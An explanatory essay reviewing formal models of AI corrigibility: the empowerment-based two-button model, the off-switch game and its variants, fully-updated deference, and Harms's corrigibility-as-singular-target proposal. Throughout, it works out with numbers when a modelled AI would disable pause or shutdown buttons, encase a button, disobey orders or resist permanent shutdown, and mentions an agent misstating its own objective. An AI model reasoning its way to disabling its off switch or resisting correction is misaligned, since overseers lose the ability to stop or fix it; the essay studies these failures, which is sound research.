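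At the other extreme, a person might want the AI off nearly all the time. Heitzig and Potham prove that when $p$ is close to 1, the AI disables both buttons if its help adds at least one unit to her power. The AI is therefore most likely to stop people from pausing it when they most want it off.

### Goals or bits

The 2026 paper gives $x$ and $y$ in bits, but its formulas raise them to the power $\alpha$, which fits the metric only if they are numbers of goals. A step at $I$ bits should contribute $2^{\alpha I}$ to the sum, which equals $X^{\alpha}$, where $X$ is the number of goals. The 2025 paper states the two values in numbers of goals. The limit of 1/11 therefore applies to someone who can attain 100 goals with the AI and 90 without it. Such an AI adds only about 11% to what the person can attain, yet it would refuse to spend more than a tenth of its time paused.

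With $\alpha = -1$, the exact condition in numbers of goals is

$$\gamma p < \frac{x+1}{y\,(y-x)}$$

Oddly, the limit on $p$ would drop from 9.2% to about 0.9% if the person could attain 1,000 goals with the AI and 900 without it, even though the AI would be no more useful in proportion. This happens because the pause button adds only one goal to her list, which matters less when the list is longer.

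The revised model describes her goals differently. Each one combines something she wants from the world with a state of the AI, such as having the house warm and the AI paused. A working pause button then doubles the number of combinations she can bring about, which adds exactly one bit. Let $K$ be the factor by which the AI multiplies her options, so that $K = 2^{y-x}$ when $x$ and $y$ are in bits. With $\alpha = -1$, each step without buttons contributes some amount $c$. A step with the AI active and the pause button working contributes $c/2$, and a paused step contributes $cK/2$. The AI keeps the pause button if

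$$(1-\gamma p)\,\frac{1}{2} + \gamma p\,\frac{K}{2} < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad \gamma p\,(K-1) < 1$$

Neither paper contains this recalculation. The table gives the resulting limits for $\gamma = 0.99$, and for comparison the limits for an AI that simply added up bits over time. The last column, for the destroy button, assumes the person hardly ever pauses the AI.

| Factor $K$ | Bits added by the AI | Keeps pause button if $p$ is below | Same, if bits were simply added up | Keeps destroy button if $q$ is below |
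|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Any value | Any value | 0.17% |
| 11 | 3.5 | 10.1% | 29% | 0.024% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.10% | 10.1% | 0.00025% |

If we read the published values of 100 and 90 as bits, the AI multiplies the person's options by 1,024. The limit on $p$ is then about 0.1% instead of 9%.

A more reassuring figure in the 2025 paper also changes. With $y$ at 100 goals and both probabilities at 1%, Heitzig and Potham reported that the AI would disable both buttons only if the person could attain about one goal or fewer without it. Under the 2026 formulas, the threshold is about 49 goals. The figures differ because the 2025 formula includes the chance that the person destroys the AI while it is paused but omits the chance that she destroys it while it is active. Adding the missing term to the 2025 formula also gives about 49. An AI that only doubled what a person could attain would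 therefore have reason to disable both buttons if she paused it 1% of the time and the values are numbers of goals.

If human power is measured in bits, an AI that is paused 1% of the time would keep the pause button until the AI multiplied the human's options by about 102. The choice of unit can therefore change how tolerant of pausing the AI looks, but in either unit its tolerance falls as it becomes more useful.

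### How far the prediction holds for a very useful AI

A factor of 1,000 is easy to reach, because ten independent yes-or-no choices, such as the ten lamps in the locked room, give 1,024 combinations. An AI that managed a person's money, travel and correspondence would give her far more choices than that. If it multiplied her options by 1,000, it would tolerate being paused for about nine hours a year. With 30 independent choices, the factor passes a billion and the tolerance falls to a few hundredths of a second a year.

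In this model, the AI accepts pausing because the person can restart it, not because of the new measure. An AI that added up bits would also keep the button, and in the row for a factor of 1,000 it would accept 100 times as much pausing. Avoiding periods of low power, a feature meant to protect people, reduces the amount of pausing the AI accepts. A designer could move the limit toward the column that allows more pausing by bringing $\alpha$ closer to zero, but the AI would then be more willing to trade a bad period in someone's life for a better one later. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham recommended settings that put $\alpha$ below −1, which makes the limit stricter than any in the table.

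The model also scores the pause button the same way as a lamp. Each adds one bit, because a person might want the AI paused or the light on. The score omits the button's purpose of protecting her from a faulty AI's mistakes, because in the model an active AI always leaves her with at least as much power as a paused one.

The metric's first step provides a better argument for the prediction. The model cuts the person's power to $x$ as soon as she pauses the AI, as if she could no longer do anything that requires its help. But if she can restart it in one step, she can still attain the same goals one step later. With $\gamma_h$ at 0.99 and $\zeta$ at 2, that delay reduces her power by about 0.03 bits, which divides her options by only 1.02, however useful the AI is. The condition for keeping the button then holds even if she pauses the AI most of the time.

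This argument depends on how long her goals can wait and how easily she can restart the AI. If a technician has to come and the restart takes 100 steps, the same calculation gives a factor of 7.5, and the AI would accept being paused about 15% of the time. A goal such as catching a falling child can't wait at all. And if she pauses the AI for retraining, the restarted system may no longer help with the same things, so the original AI could estimate that pausing it is as bad as destroying it. The prediction that the AI will permit pausing is therefore most reliable for short interruptions by someone who is likely to want the same AI back, and least reliable for pauses meant to correct it.

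Two further assumptions make the model more favorable to the pause button than a full calculation might be. The first is that $p$ can be small. In the 2025 paper, the AI predicts what people will do by drawing their goals at random with equal chances. In the revised model, half of the goals that involve the pause button have the AI paused, so the same method would put $p$ near one half. With power measured in bits, the AI would then disable the button if it more than tripled her options. Heitzig and Potham instead set $p$ directly, which amounts to giving the AI a forecast of how often she will want it off.

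The second assumption is that only one person is affected. If thousands of people rely on the same AI, one person who pauses it takes power from all of them, and the others may all be unable to restart it. Heitzig and Potham allow for this in words by making an exception for pauses that would temporarily take too much power from the people who rely on the AI. Pauses of a widely used system would often fall under that exception.

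### Refusals that raise human power

Heitzig and Potham leave open whether refusing to be paused or destroyed is undesirable, since their AI would refuse only when this raised human power as the metric measures it. They also leave this open for several other effects, such as manipulating people's beliefs about one another. Some refusals are easy to defend on this ground. If the woman reaches for the pause button while her assistant is holding up a collapsing ceiling, even a short interruption could leave her with no options at all, and few people would want the assistant to comply before she was clear.

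The objection is that people install an off switch partly in case the AI's calculations are wrong, but the AI uses those same calculations when it decides to refuse. It estimates $x$, $y$ and $p$ itself, so the faults that make a switch necessary can also lead the AI to disable it. Suppose a faulty assistant halves the woman's options but believes that it multiplies them by 1,000. It will disable the pause button if it expects to be paused more than 0.1% of the time. She is also likely to want to pause it more often because it is getting in her way, and a higher $p$ makes it more likely to disable the button.

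The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes corrigibility as a response to this prospect. Programmers who expect to make mistakes want an AI that lets them destroy or reprogram it because it accepts that it is probably flawed. Potham has also supported a stricter aim. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose an AI that preserves itself only to maintain its principal's control over it. Such an AI would have no reason to keep itself running by taking that control away, even if doing so gave the principal more options in other ways.

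Heitzig and Potham call for independent experts to look for failures in their whole approach, and they warn that an AI could adopt a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, particularly of how people behave. They also recommend that the AI maximize its score only softly, choosing better-scoring actions more often but not always choosing the best, because their metric will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. However, the proof about the two buttons assumes that the AI always chooses the best-scoring action.

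Soft maximization would not help much here. If an AI multiplies a person's options by 1,000 and expects her to pause it 1% of the time, disabling the pause button scores about 2.4 bits better than leaving it on. With the degree of softness that Heitzig and Potham used in a small simulation in 2025, the AI would be almost 5,000 times as likely to disable the button as to leave it on. A much softer setting would protect the button better, but the AI would also choose poor actions more often in everything else it does. Two of Heitzig and Potham's other suggestions, having the AI account for its own possible corruption and letting it gradually learn people's actual goals, would add uncertainties that the button model leaves out.

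Heitzig raised a further worry in a 2026 forum comment about a software agent that he runs on a language model, Claude Opus 4.6. He instructed the agent to increase human empowerment and explicitly not to maximize it, yet the agent often tells people that it is trying to maximize it. He doubts that anyone can verify the safety of a system that has learned how to make decisions, and would prefer to write the decision procedure by hand, including a filter that rules out actions likely to reduce human power. His design still uses a learned model of the world, so the estimates of how useful the AI is, and of how often people will want it off, would be learned too.

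## Deference from uncertainty in the off-switch game

Heitzig and Potham's AI forecasts how often a person will pause it. In the off-switch game, a rival account, the AI also considers why she would want to stop it. If it aims to give her what she wants but isn't sure what that is, her decision to switch it off is evidence that it was about to do something wrong. Such an AI may do better by not interfering with the switch.

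### The moves and the payoffs

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, built a two-player model of this idea. Suppose an assistant is considering whether to throw out a box of old letters from its principal's attic. The action is worth $U$ to her, which is positive if she would be glad of the space and negative if she would miss the letters. She knows $U$, while the assistant has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The assistant moves first and can do one of three things:

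- act at once, bypassing the off switch, which is worth $U$;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- tell her what it plans and wait, after which she either lets it go ahead, for $U$, or switches it off, for 0.

The assistant's score is always the same number as hers, so the two have the same aim and differ only in what they know. Its incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

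Here $\pi(U)$ is the chance that she lets the action go ahead when it is worth $U$ to her. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of acting at once or switching itself off, whichever is higher. If $\Delta$ is positive, the assistant does best to leave the switch working and wait for her decision.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if the person is rational, meaning that she allows the action when $U$ is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Waiting then yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. That is always at least as much as acting or switching off would yield, so the average can't be lower either. $\Delta$ is strictly positive if the assistant thinks that $U$ could be either positive or negative, because waiting avoids the loss that acting would risk and keeps the gain that switching off would give up.

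The theorem is related to a standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Here the information is the sign of $U$, which the person's choice reveals. If she pressed the switch with a fixed probability regardless of the action's value, her choice would reveal nothing about $U$. The expected payoff from waiting would then be a weighted average of the expected payoffs from acting and switching off, so it could never exceed the larger of the two.

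### A worked example

Suppose the assistant thinks $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $6 - 4 = 2$, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a rational person to decide is worth 6, because she stops the assistant whenever $U$ is −10. The incentive to wait is therefore $6 - 2 = 4$.

If she makes the wrong choice with chance $e$, waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times (1-e) \times 10 - 0.4 \times e \times 10 = 6 - 10e$$

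This is more than 2 as long as $e$ is below 0.4, the assistant's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and the possible loss are the same size, an assistant that leans toward acting will defer if the person is less likely to make a mistake than it is. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reformulates the game in terms of two such probabilities, one for the AI's belief and one for the person's rationality.

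An assistant certain that $U$ is +10 expects 10 from acting and $10 - 10e$ from waiting. Even an error rate of one in a million gives it a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as a corollary that an AI with no doubt about $U$ does best to wait only if the person never errs. The table adds two cases between these extremes. The possible gain is 10 in every row.

| Chance that the action is good | Possible loss | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Defers if the person's error rate is below |
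|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 2 | $6 - 10e$ | 40% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 9.8 | $9.9 - 10e$ | 1% |
| 0.99 | 500 | 4.9 | $9.9 - 14.9e$ | 34% |
| 1 | None | 10 | $10 - 10e$ | Never defers if she errs at all |

An assistant that is 99% confident in its action can still defer to a very fallible person if it believes that being wrong could cause a large loss. A more capable AI will usually be more confident, so its deference may depend on how much weight it gives to unlikely disasters.

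### Fallible supervisors

People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $\beta$ measures how error-prone the person is. In the example, she would err 12% of the time with a $\beta$ of 5, and would reach the 40% limit with a $\beta$ of about 25. If the AI's belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive to wait becomes

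$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

where $\pi'$ is how steeply her chance of approving rises with the value of the action, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the AI's best guess. The second term is what the AI would expect to lose if her interventions were as random as lightning. The first term is what it gains because they depend on $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about where to go and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so $\Delta$ is negative, and they think it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

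In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty made it defer more readily but help less, because an AI that disregards what it has learned about a person can't tell which action to propose. Its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from, which suggests that making an AI very unsure to secure its deference will make it even less useful in complex work.

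Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumptions about normal distributions and about the form of human error. They show that the AI's choice depends on only five numbers, whatever the shape of its beliefs. Let $p$ be the chance that the action is good, $g$ its average benefit if it is good, and $h$ its average harm if it is bad. Let $f$ be the chance that the person stops a good action, and $r$ the chance that she stops a bad one. The AI prefers waiting to acting if

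$$p\,f\,g < (1-p)\,r\,h$$

(The printed theorem mislabels one of the probabilities, but its proof leads to this condition.) The left side is the expected loss from her false alarms, and the right side is the expected harm she prevents.

Her two kinds of mistake affect the condition very differently. Suppose that in the example she never stops a good action but misses nine bad ones out of ten. She forgoes no benefit and prevents an expected harm of 0.4, so the assistant waits. If instead she stops every bad action but also 70% of the good ones, she prevents an expected harm of 4 but forgoes an expected benefit of 4.2, so the assistant disables the switch. A cautious supervisor who stops the assistant whenever she has doubts is therefore more likely to have her switch disabled than a careless one who rarely uses it.

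### Disobedience that benefits the person

When an AI can tell that a person's order is a mistake, obeying it makes her worse off by her own standards. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this loss in a repeated game. In each round the person orders an action, and the AI either carries it out or does something else. It does not know her preferences at first but learns about them from her orders.

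They prove that an AI that picks the best action, given everything it has learned, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, because obeying is always one of its options. They also prove that this AI obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational, since each order then shows that the action she chose is the best one. With a fallible person, the AI learns her preferences more accurately over time, until it follows her orders only when they are right. Suppose a woman has asked for a 7 a.m. alarm every day for a year, and one night she sets it for 7 p.m. by mistake. An assistant of this kind would correct the error. It could also interpret an order to shut down as a mistake.

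Milli and colleagues think a car should let its owner take over when she finds that it is driving too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident. However, their theorems assume that the AI has an accurate model of the person. In their simulations, AIs whose models left out features of the world that the person cared about disobeyed more than they should have, because they couldn't make sense of orders based on those features. Some did worse than they would have by always obeying. AIs whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient, and still did better than if they had always obeyed.

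How an AI learns her preferences also affects when it defers. Milli and colleagues compared two AIs. The theoretically best one combines her orders with its prior (the probabilities it started with), while a simpler one adopts whichever preferences best explain her orders. The simpler AI follows her first order if any AI that infers preferences would. Misjudging how error-prone she is doesn't change the simpler AI's behavior, but it may change the theoretically best AI's.

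They used this to design a safety check. The AI obeys the first ten orders regardless, and tests whether its own model would have led it to follow them. If the model fails the test, the AI goes on obeying. They advise aiming in the long run for machines that decide intelligently when to follow orders, and until then making sure that any errors are on the side of obedience. Researchers still disagree about when a machine should refuse an order. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, accept that a machine may sometimes be right to refuse, but say human operators should not accept every refusal, because machines are sometimes wrong too.

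### When the AI's model is wrong

The beliefs that are supposed to make an AI defer may contain the fault that makes people want to switch it off. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a small game. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the model from which the off-switch game derives. The AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the AI calculates 54 where the true value is −50.

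A faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because both of the values it considers possible, 2 and 54, are higher than 1. In 5% of games the AI is faulty and the true value is −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does. Adding an off switch that the AI may choose to obey doesn't change this, because shutting down is worth 0 and the AI would still value the risky action at 2 or more whatever it concluded from a press. Even if the AI is uncertain about what the person wants and updates correctly on her instruction, it will still refuse to stop.

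Carey then gives the AI a hard-coded rule to shut down when told to. The person can ask for the safe action and press the switch if the AI disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9. The improvement comes entirely from the rule, and it disappears if the faulty AI can bypass the point where the switch takes effect.

The theorems of Hadfield-Menell and of Milli do not cover this AI, because they assume that its beliefs about the person follow correctly from the evidence. Carey notes that an error in the prior would cause the same trouble as an error in the reward function. He considers errors likely, since exact reasoning about every possible set of human values is far too slow and programmers will have to use shortcuts. The safety check of Milli and colleagues would not catch all of these errors. Suppose the person always orders a good action, and the AI instead carries out a bad one that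 it can't tell apart from the good one. The AI will believe that it has predicted every order perfectly and will pass the check. If the good action is shutting down, the AI will ignore every instruction to shut down.

The 10% error rate is an assumption, and the game gives no estimate of how often real systems would fail this way. It does show that, to defer when it is mistaken, an AI must be uncertain about the thing it has wrong. An assistant that is unsure whether its principal wants her letters, but is certain that its method of finding out is reliable, will not defer to her when that method is at fault.

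### Once the AI has learned all it can

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their model has an important limit, because the person's use of the switch is the AI's only source of information about $U$. If the AI had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. Suppose the assistant could find out from the woman's diary whether she wants to keep the letters. Blocking the switch and acting on what the diary says would be worth 6, the same as waiting for a rational person. But waiting for a person who errs with chance $e$ is worth only $6 - 10e$, so the assistant would do better to block the switch unless reading the diary reduced its payoff by more than $10e$. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accordingly treats access to other information as a separate threat to deference, alongside the AI's overconfidence and the person's irrationality.

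Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. An AI that is unsure of its goal, and believes that humans know it, has some reason to let them shut it down. But it may do better by avoiding shutdown, learning as much as it can about the goal by observing people, and then pursuing the goal itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, and if it can foresee this, it already has a reason to resist shutdown.

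*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives a deliberately absurd example in which an AI considers only three theories of what people want, namely blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. People actually want none of these. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch, which all but rules out blue. Whether the AI then bets on one of the other two theories or divides its efforts between them, it expects only half of what it could achieve if it knew which was right. If people left to themselves would achieve more than half, by the standard of whichever theory is right, the AI does better to let them switch it off. But if it can resist, ask them whether they prefer red or yellow, and then act on the answer, it expects to achieve the full amount.

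A designer might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can never find out which theory is right. According to Arbital, that would also remove the AI's reason to defer, because it would believe that people pressing the switch couldn't help it find the right theory. The AI would then pursue the average of its theories as if that were a fixed goal.

Stuart Russell, one of the creators of the off-switch game, disputed the objection, arguing that an AI that starts from a broad prior and narrows it down would still let people shut it off, for the reasons given in the original paper. He also said that a method for learning human values is real progress even if it is incomplete, just as a procedure for calculating square roots is better than a guess at one particular root. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute had raised the objection, agreed that learning values is easier than writing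 them down, but replied that this does not help with shutdown. An AI that learns the wrong values, he argued, will still serve those values better by extracting the information it needs from people and continuing to operate.

The two sides disagree mainly about the AI's prior. If the prior gives some weight to what people actually want, and the evidence is good enough, the AI will learn what they want. If it then refused to shut down, it would be correct that shutdown was bad for them. Arbital accepts that such a prior would solve the main problem and that designers could then let the AI improve itself, but claims that nobody knows how to write one. On that view, deference fades whether or not the AI has learned the right values, so people also lose it when the values are wrong and they need to shut the AI down.

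The objection is weaker while the AI still has much to learn and people are its best source. How soon it applies depends on how far ahead the AI plans. In a single round, with no other source of information, a person's decision is the best evidence available. An AI that plans years ahead can weigh a short period of learning against a long period of acting on what it has learned, and a permanent shutdown now would prevent both. Arbital suggests that a lasting solution would need an AI that expects its reasoning about its goal to be wrong even after correcting for that expectation, and that treats an attempt to shut it down as a sign of such an error, but nobody had worked out how to build one.

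### When the AI knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption and finds that an AI can have a reason to bypass the switch even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its aim.

In the paper's main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has either legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0, and only the AI can see which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

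| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, she has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she switches the AI off. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she lets the code run. The overall average is 1. The pair does best if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code then yields 1 on average, while modern code yields 5 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0, where she switches the AI off. This raises the overall average to 7/4, partly because she can now infer that the code is modern when the AI waits.

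Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows, and need never defer if it knows everything relevant that she knows. Even so, giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always defers when she can see only the first digit of the version number, but runs one type of code without asking when she can see the full number.

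Communication between the human and the AI helps only if they can share enough information. If the AI in the first example could tell the human which code it had, she could run the two good combinations and stop the two bad ones, for an average payoff of 2, and the AI could leave every decision to her. But Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the AI one additional message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. Improving communication without making it complete may therefore reduce deference.

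When an AI bypasses the switch in these games, it does so because that benefits the person, according to the payoffs. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoffs may leave out part of what she cares about, so she would not always want the policy that maximizes them. They also leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice. *Human Control* gives four conditions that together ensure that an assistant of this kind shuts down when a vigilant human would want it to. The AI must know what the person values, know everything she has observed, and have control over its own shutdown, and she must never ask for a shutdown that isn't needed. The second and last conditions could easily fail when a capable AI deals with a busy person.

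### Learning from a person's choices

The original game also doesn't model how the AI forms its beliefs. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a first step in which the person tells the AI her preferences through a list of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter she likes better in a risotto. The AI uses these to estimate how much she would like every possible amount. It then considers a new recipe and can make it at once, keep her usual one, or let her decide. The person is boundedly rational, which here means that she may choose at random between options she likes almost equally.

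Their results match those of the original game. The AI has no reason to avoid deferring to a rational person, and it defers to a boundedly rational person only if it is uncertain about her preferences. Even then it may not defer, because her errors may outweigh its uncertainty. They also consider the case where asking the person lowers utility. An AI that is certain of her preferences then never defers, even if she is perfectly rational. An uncertain AI defers only if her answer is worth the loss, so in the example of the letters the assistant would stop consulting a rational person if each question lowered utility by more than 4.

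Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each sent 30 comparisons, with some errors, and tried four ways of estimating their preferences. Three methods produced a range of plausible tastes, and AIs that used them sometimes deferred. The fourth produced a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, and an AI that used it never deferred. The researchers conclude that designers should avoid models that do not represent their own uncertainty. The simulation adds little to the proof, since an AI with a single estimate has no uncertainty for the person to resolve and always expects the person's errors to make things worse. Benavoli and colleagues also count every failure to defer as disabling the switch, although a system that cooks without asking may still stop when someone turns it off.

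A sequel, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), identifies a way training could weaken deference. Developers of language models commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. People who are forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. This looks irrational to the AI, although they only struggle to choose because the answers are good in different ways. An AI that has learned to regard people as erratic will give less weight to their decision to switch it off.

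### What a press can correct

The AI in these models defers because it may be wrong about what the person wants, and her decision can correct it. An empowerment-maximizing assistant has no belief about what she wants, so pressing the off switch cannot correct one. In Heitzig and Potham's model of the two buttons, the chance of a press does not depend on how well the AI is serving her. A press is therefore equivalent to lightning striking the switch in the off-switch game, so the AI gains nothing by waiting for it.

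## The view that an AI should protect the person's power to correct it

If an AI's objective gives it no reason to value being switched off, a designer can change what the objective counts. On this view, the AI should preserve the person's power to see what it is doing, change it and stop it. Her other options matter only if they affect that power or if she gives an order about them.

Max Harms makes the fullest case for this view in *CAST* (2024), a series of essays whose title stands for "corrigibility as singular target". Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He calls an AI corrigible if it robustly acts to let its principal freely fix flaws in its structure, thoughts and actions, including the consequences of those actions, without creating problems the principal didn't foresee. "Robustly" means that the AI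 keeps doing this even when damaged or partly mistaken. "Freely" rules out an AI that gets the corrections it likes by controlling the person who makes them.

Potham and Harms explain the idea to language models through short stories, each with a verdict on whether the agent is corrigible. In one story, an agent buys food because it reasons that a hungry principal will be worse at correcting it. They judge this agent not corrigible, because it should only have suggested the trip. In another, an agent discovers a cheap treatment for stomach ulcers and leaves it in its journal, having decided that it wasn't worth the principal's attention. They judge this agent corrigible. An empowerment-maximizing assistant would probably have bought the food and announced the treatment, since both give people more options.

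### Why correction would be the only goal

In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms argued that it is fragile to give an AI a useful goal, such as curing cancer, and add corrigibility as a second goal, because the useful goal gives the AI reasons to resist correction. If corrigibility is the only goal, the AI works on cancer because its principal told it to, and it has no reason to continue once she tells it to stop.

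Harms also considers corrigibility a much simpler idea than human values, so he thinks training has a better chance of getting it nearly right. With most goals, an AI that learns a slightly wrong version will defend it. But he expects a nearly corrigible AI to help people correct its remaining flaws, although he is unsure whether this tendency would outweigh pressures in the other direction.

The resulting AI has no morals of its own. In one of Potham and Harms's stories, the principal orders the agent to kill a burglar. The agent warns that this can't be undone and suggests disabling the burglar instead, but it obeys when the principal insists. Potham and Harms want technical limits on some harmful actions, no matter what the principal orders. Those limits would have to come from outside the AI's objective, because in their stories, an agent that refuses to write Holocaust-denial propaganda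 counts as not corrigible.

An AI could also be too eager to protect a person's power to correct it. Another agent in the stories half-follows its principal around so that the principal can always correct it. It leaves the principal alone only after the principal explains that rest will make them better at correcting it. Potham and Harms count this agent as corrigible too.

### The shutdown-button problem

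MIRI researchers posed a small test case for these ideas in 2015. An AI whose ordinary job is to make paperclips acts first and can tamper with a shutdown button. The person then presses the button or leaves it alone, and the AI acts again.

Harms starts with a scoring rule that looks sensible:

- one point per paperclip if nobody presses the button;
- 100 points if someone presses it and the AI shuts down;
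- minus 100 if someone presses it and the AI keeps going;
- minus 100 if the AI destroys the button.

An AI with this rule will shut down when someone presses the button. But if it expects to make a million paperclips, it will use its first move to make sure that nobody can, for instance by encasing the button in concrete. If it expects to make only ten, it will press the button itself. Replacing the button with a spoken command doesn't help. The AI will obey the command, but it will also try to control whether anyone gives it, which it can do by silencing people or frightening them into giving it.

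One response is to give the AI, when it shuts down, exactly the score it would have expected if no one had pressed the shutdown button. It then has no reason to encourage or prevent a press. Harms objects that such an AI also has no reason to repair a broken button or to build the same indifference into its successors. It could still kill everyone who might obstruct its paperclip production in some way other than pressing the button.

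His own sketch scores the AI's relationship with the person. The AI gets 50 points if the person exists and can give commands that reflect her preferences, gets 100 if it followed her commands, and loses 200 if it manipulated her, which includes disabling or killing her. Suppose she has ordered paperclips, and pressing the button counts as a new order to stop.

| What the AI does | Points |
|---|---|
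| Makes paperclips, and she never presses the button | 150 |
| Shuts down when she presses it | 150 |
| Keeps working after she presses it | 50 |
| Blocks the button beforehand and keeps working | −50 at best |

The first two outcomes are worth the same, so the AI gains nothing by steering her toward either. Harms adds that the AI would still generally prefer to stay on, because it can protect her more easily while running. Only the penalty for manipulation keeps it from acting on that preference, and this safeguard works only if the AI can recognize manipulation, which Harms considers the hard part of corrigibility.

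### Harms's formal measure

To make the sketch precise, Harms needed a measure of how far the world responds to what a person does. He compares how well things go by her values when she acts on them with how well they go when she acts on unrelated ones. In simplified notation,

$$\text{power} = \mathbb{E}\big[v(f(v', a_v))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[v(f(v', a_{v'}))\big]$$

Here $v$ and $v'$ are two sets of values drawn at random from a fixed distribution that favours simple ones. The action $a_v$ is what she would do if she held the values $v$, and $f(v', a)$ is the outcome when her values are $v'$ and her action is $a$. Both terms score the outcome by $v$, but her action comes from $v$ only in the first term.

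Harms's example is a queen, Alice, who rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders pizza 90% of the time and each of the other two 5%. If her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time, and otherwise bring one of the other two, her meals are worth 44.5 on average. If her orders had come from random values, she would have received each food equally often, for an average of 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31. With servants who always bring what she orders, it rises to about 57.

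Other servants might read her face and bring her favourite food whatever she orders. She then eats better than ever, but her power by this measure is zero, because her orders no longer change what they bring. She would likewise have no power over an AI that had learned her preferences so well that it ignored her instructions, even if she were delighted with the results.

An AI that maximized only the person's power might increase it by changing what she wants. Harms therefore multiplies the AI's contribution to her power by a second factor, which compares the values she is likely to have with the values she would have if the AI did nothing. The factor is 1 if the two match and falls toward 0 as they diverge. He concedes that this factor is crude. It would penalize an AI for teaching her philosophy if she changed her mind as a result, and it requires the AI to understand her values at least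 roughly.

To see how the measure applies to shutdown, suppose the woman may want any of eight outcomes, one of which is that her assistant is off for good. Under the fixed distribution, she is equally likely to want each of them. The outcome she wants is worth 1 and the others 0, and she always orders what she wants.

| Assistant's policy | First term | Second term | Her power |
|---|---|---|---|
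| Obeys every order | 1 | 1/8 | 0.875 |
| Obeys every order except shutdown | 7/8 | 1/8 | 0.75 |
| Shuts itself off before she gives an order | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |

The assistant does best by waiting for her order and obeying it, even if the order is to shut down for good. It doesn't matter how likely she is to want this, because the measure uses the fixed distribution instead of a forecast. Heitzig and Potham's AI, by contrast, had a reason to disable the button if it was likely enough that the button would be pressed.

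### From one order to many

This result applies to a single order. Harms extended the measure to a longer period by averaging her power over all the steps, and noticed that the case for obeying a shutdown order then becomes less clear. An AI that is permanently off cannot respond to her later orders, and the average gives those later steps the same weight as the present one.

Suppose the woman gives an order at each of ten steps, each order concerns only that step, and each time there is a 10% chance that she orders permanent shutdown. An assistant that obeys every order gives her 0.875 for each step it is still running, or about 5.7 in total. One that ignores only shutdown orders gives her 0.75 at every step, or 7.5 in total. The assistant therefore refuses to be shut down so that she can keep correcting it in every other way. It would obey shutdown orders only if their chance were below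 about 3.5% per step, which is almost the same limit as for the empowerment-maximizing assistant in the earlier ten-step example.

An AI that counts only the person's power to correct it may therefore still resist shutdown, because it can hoard this power just as it can hoard money or options. Harms saw the same danger and suggested giving most of the weight to the present. If the present gets all the weight, the assistant compares 0.875 with 0.75 at the moment of the order, and obeys.

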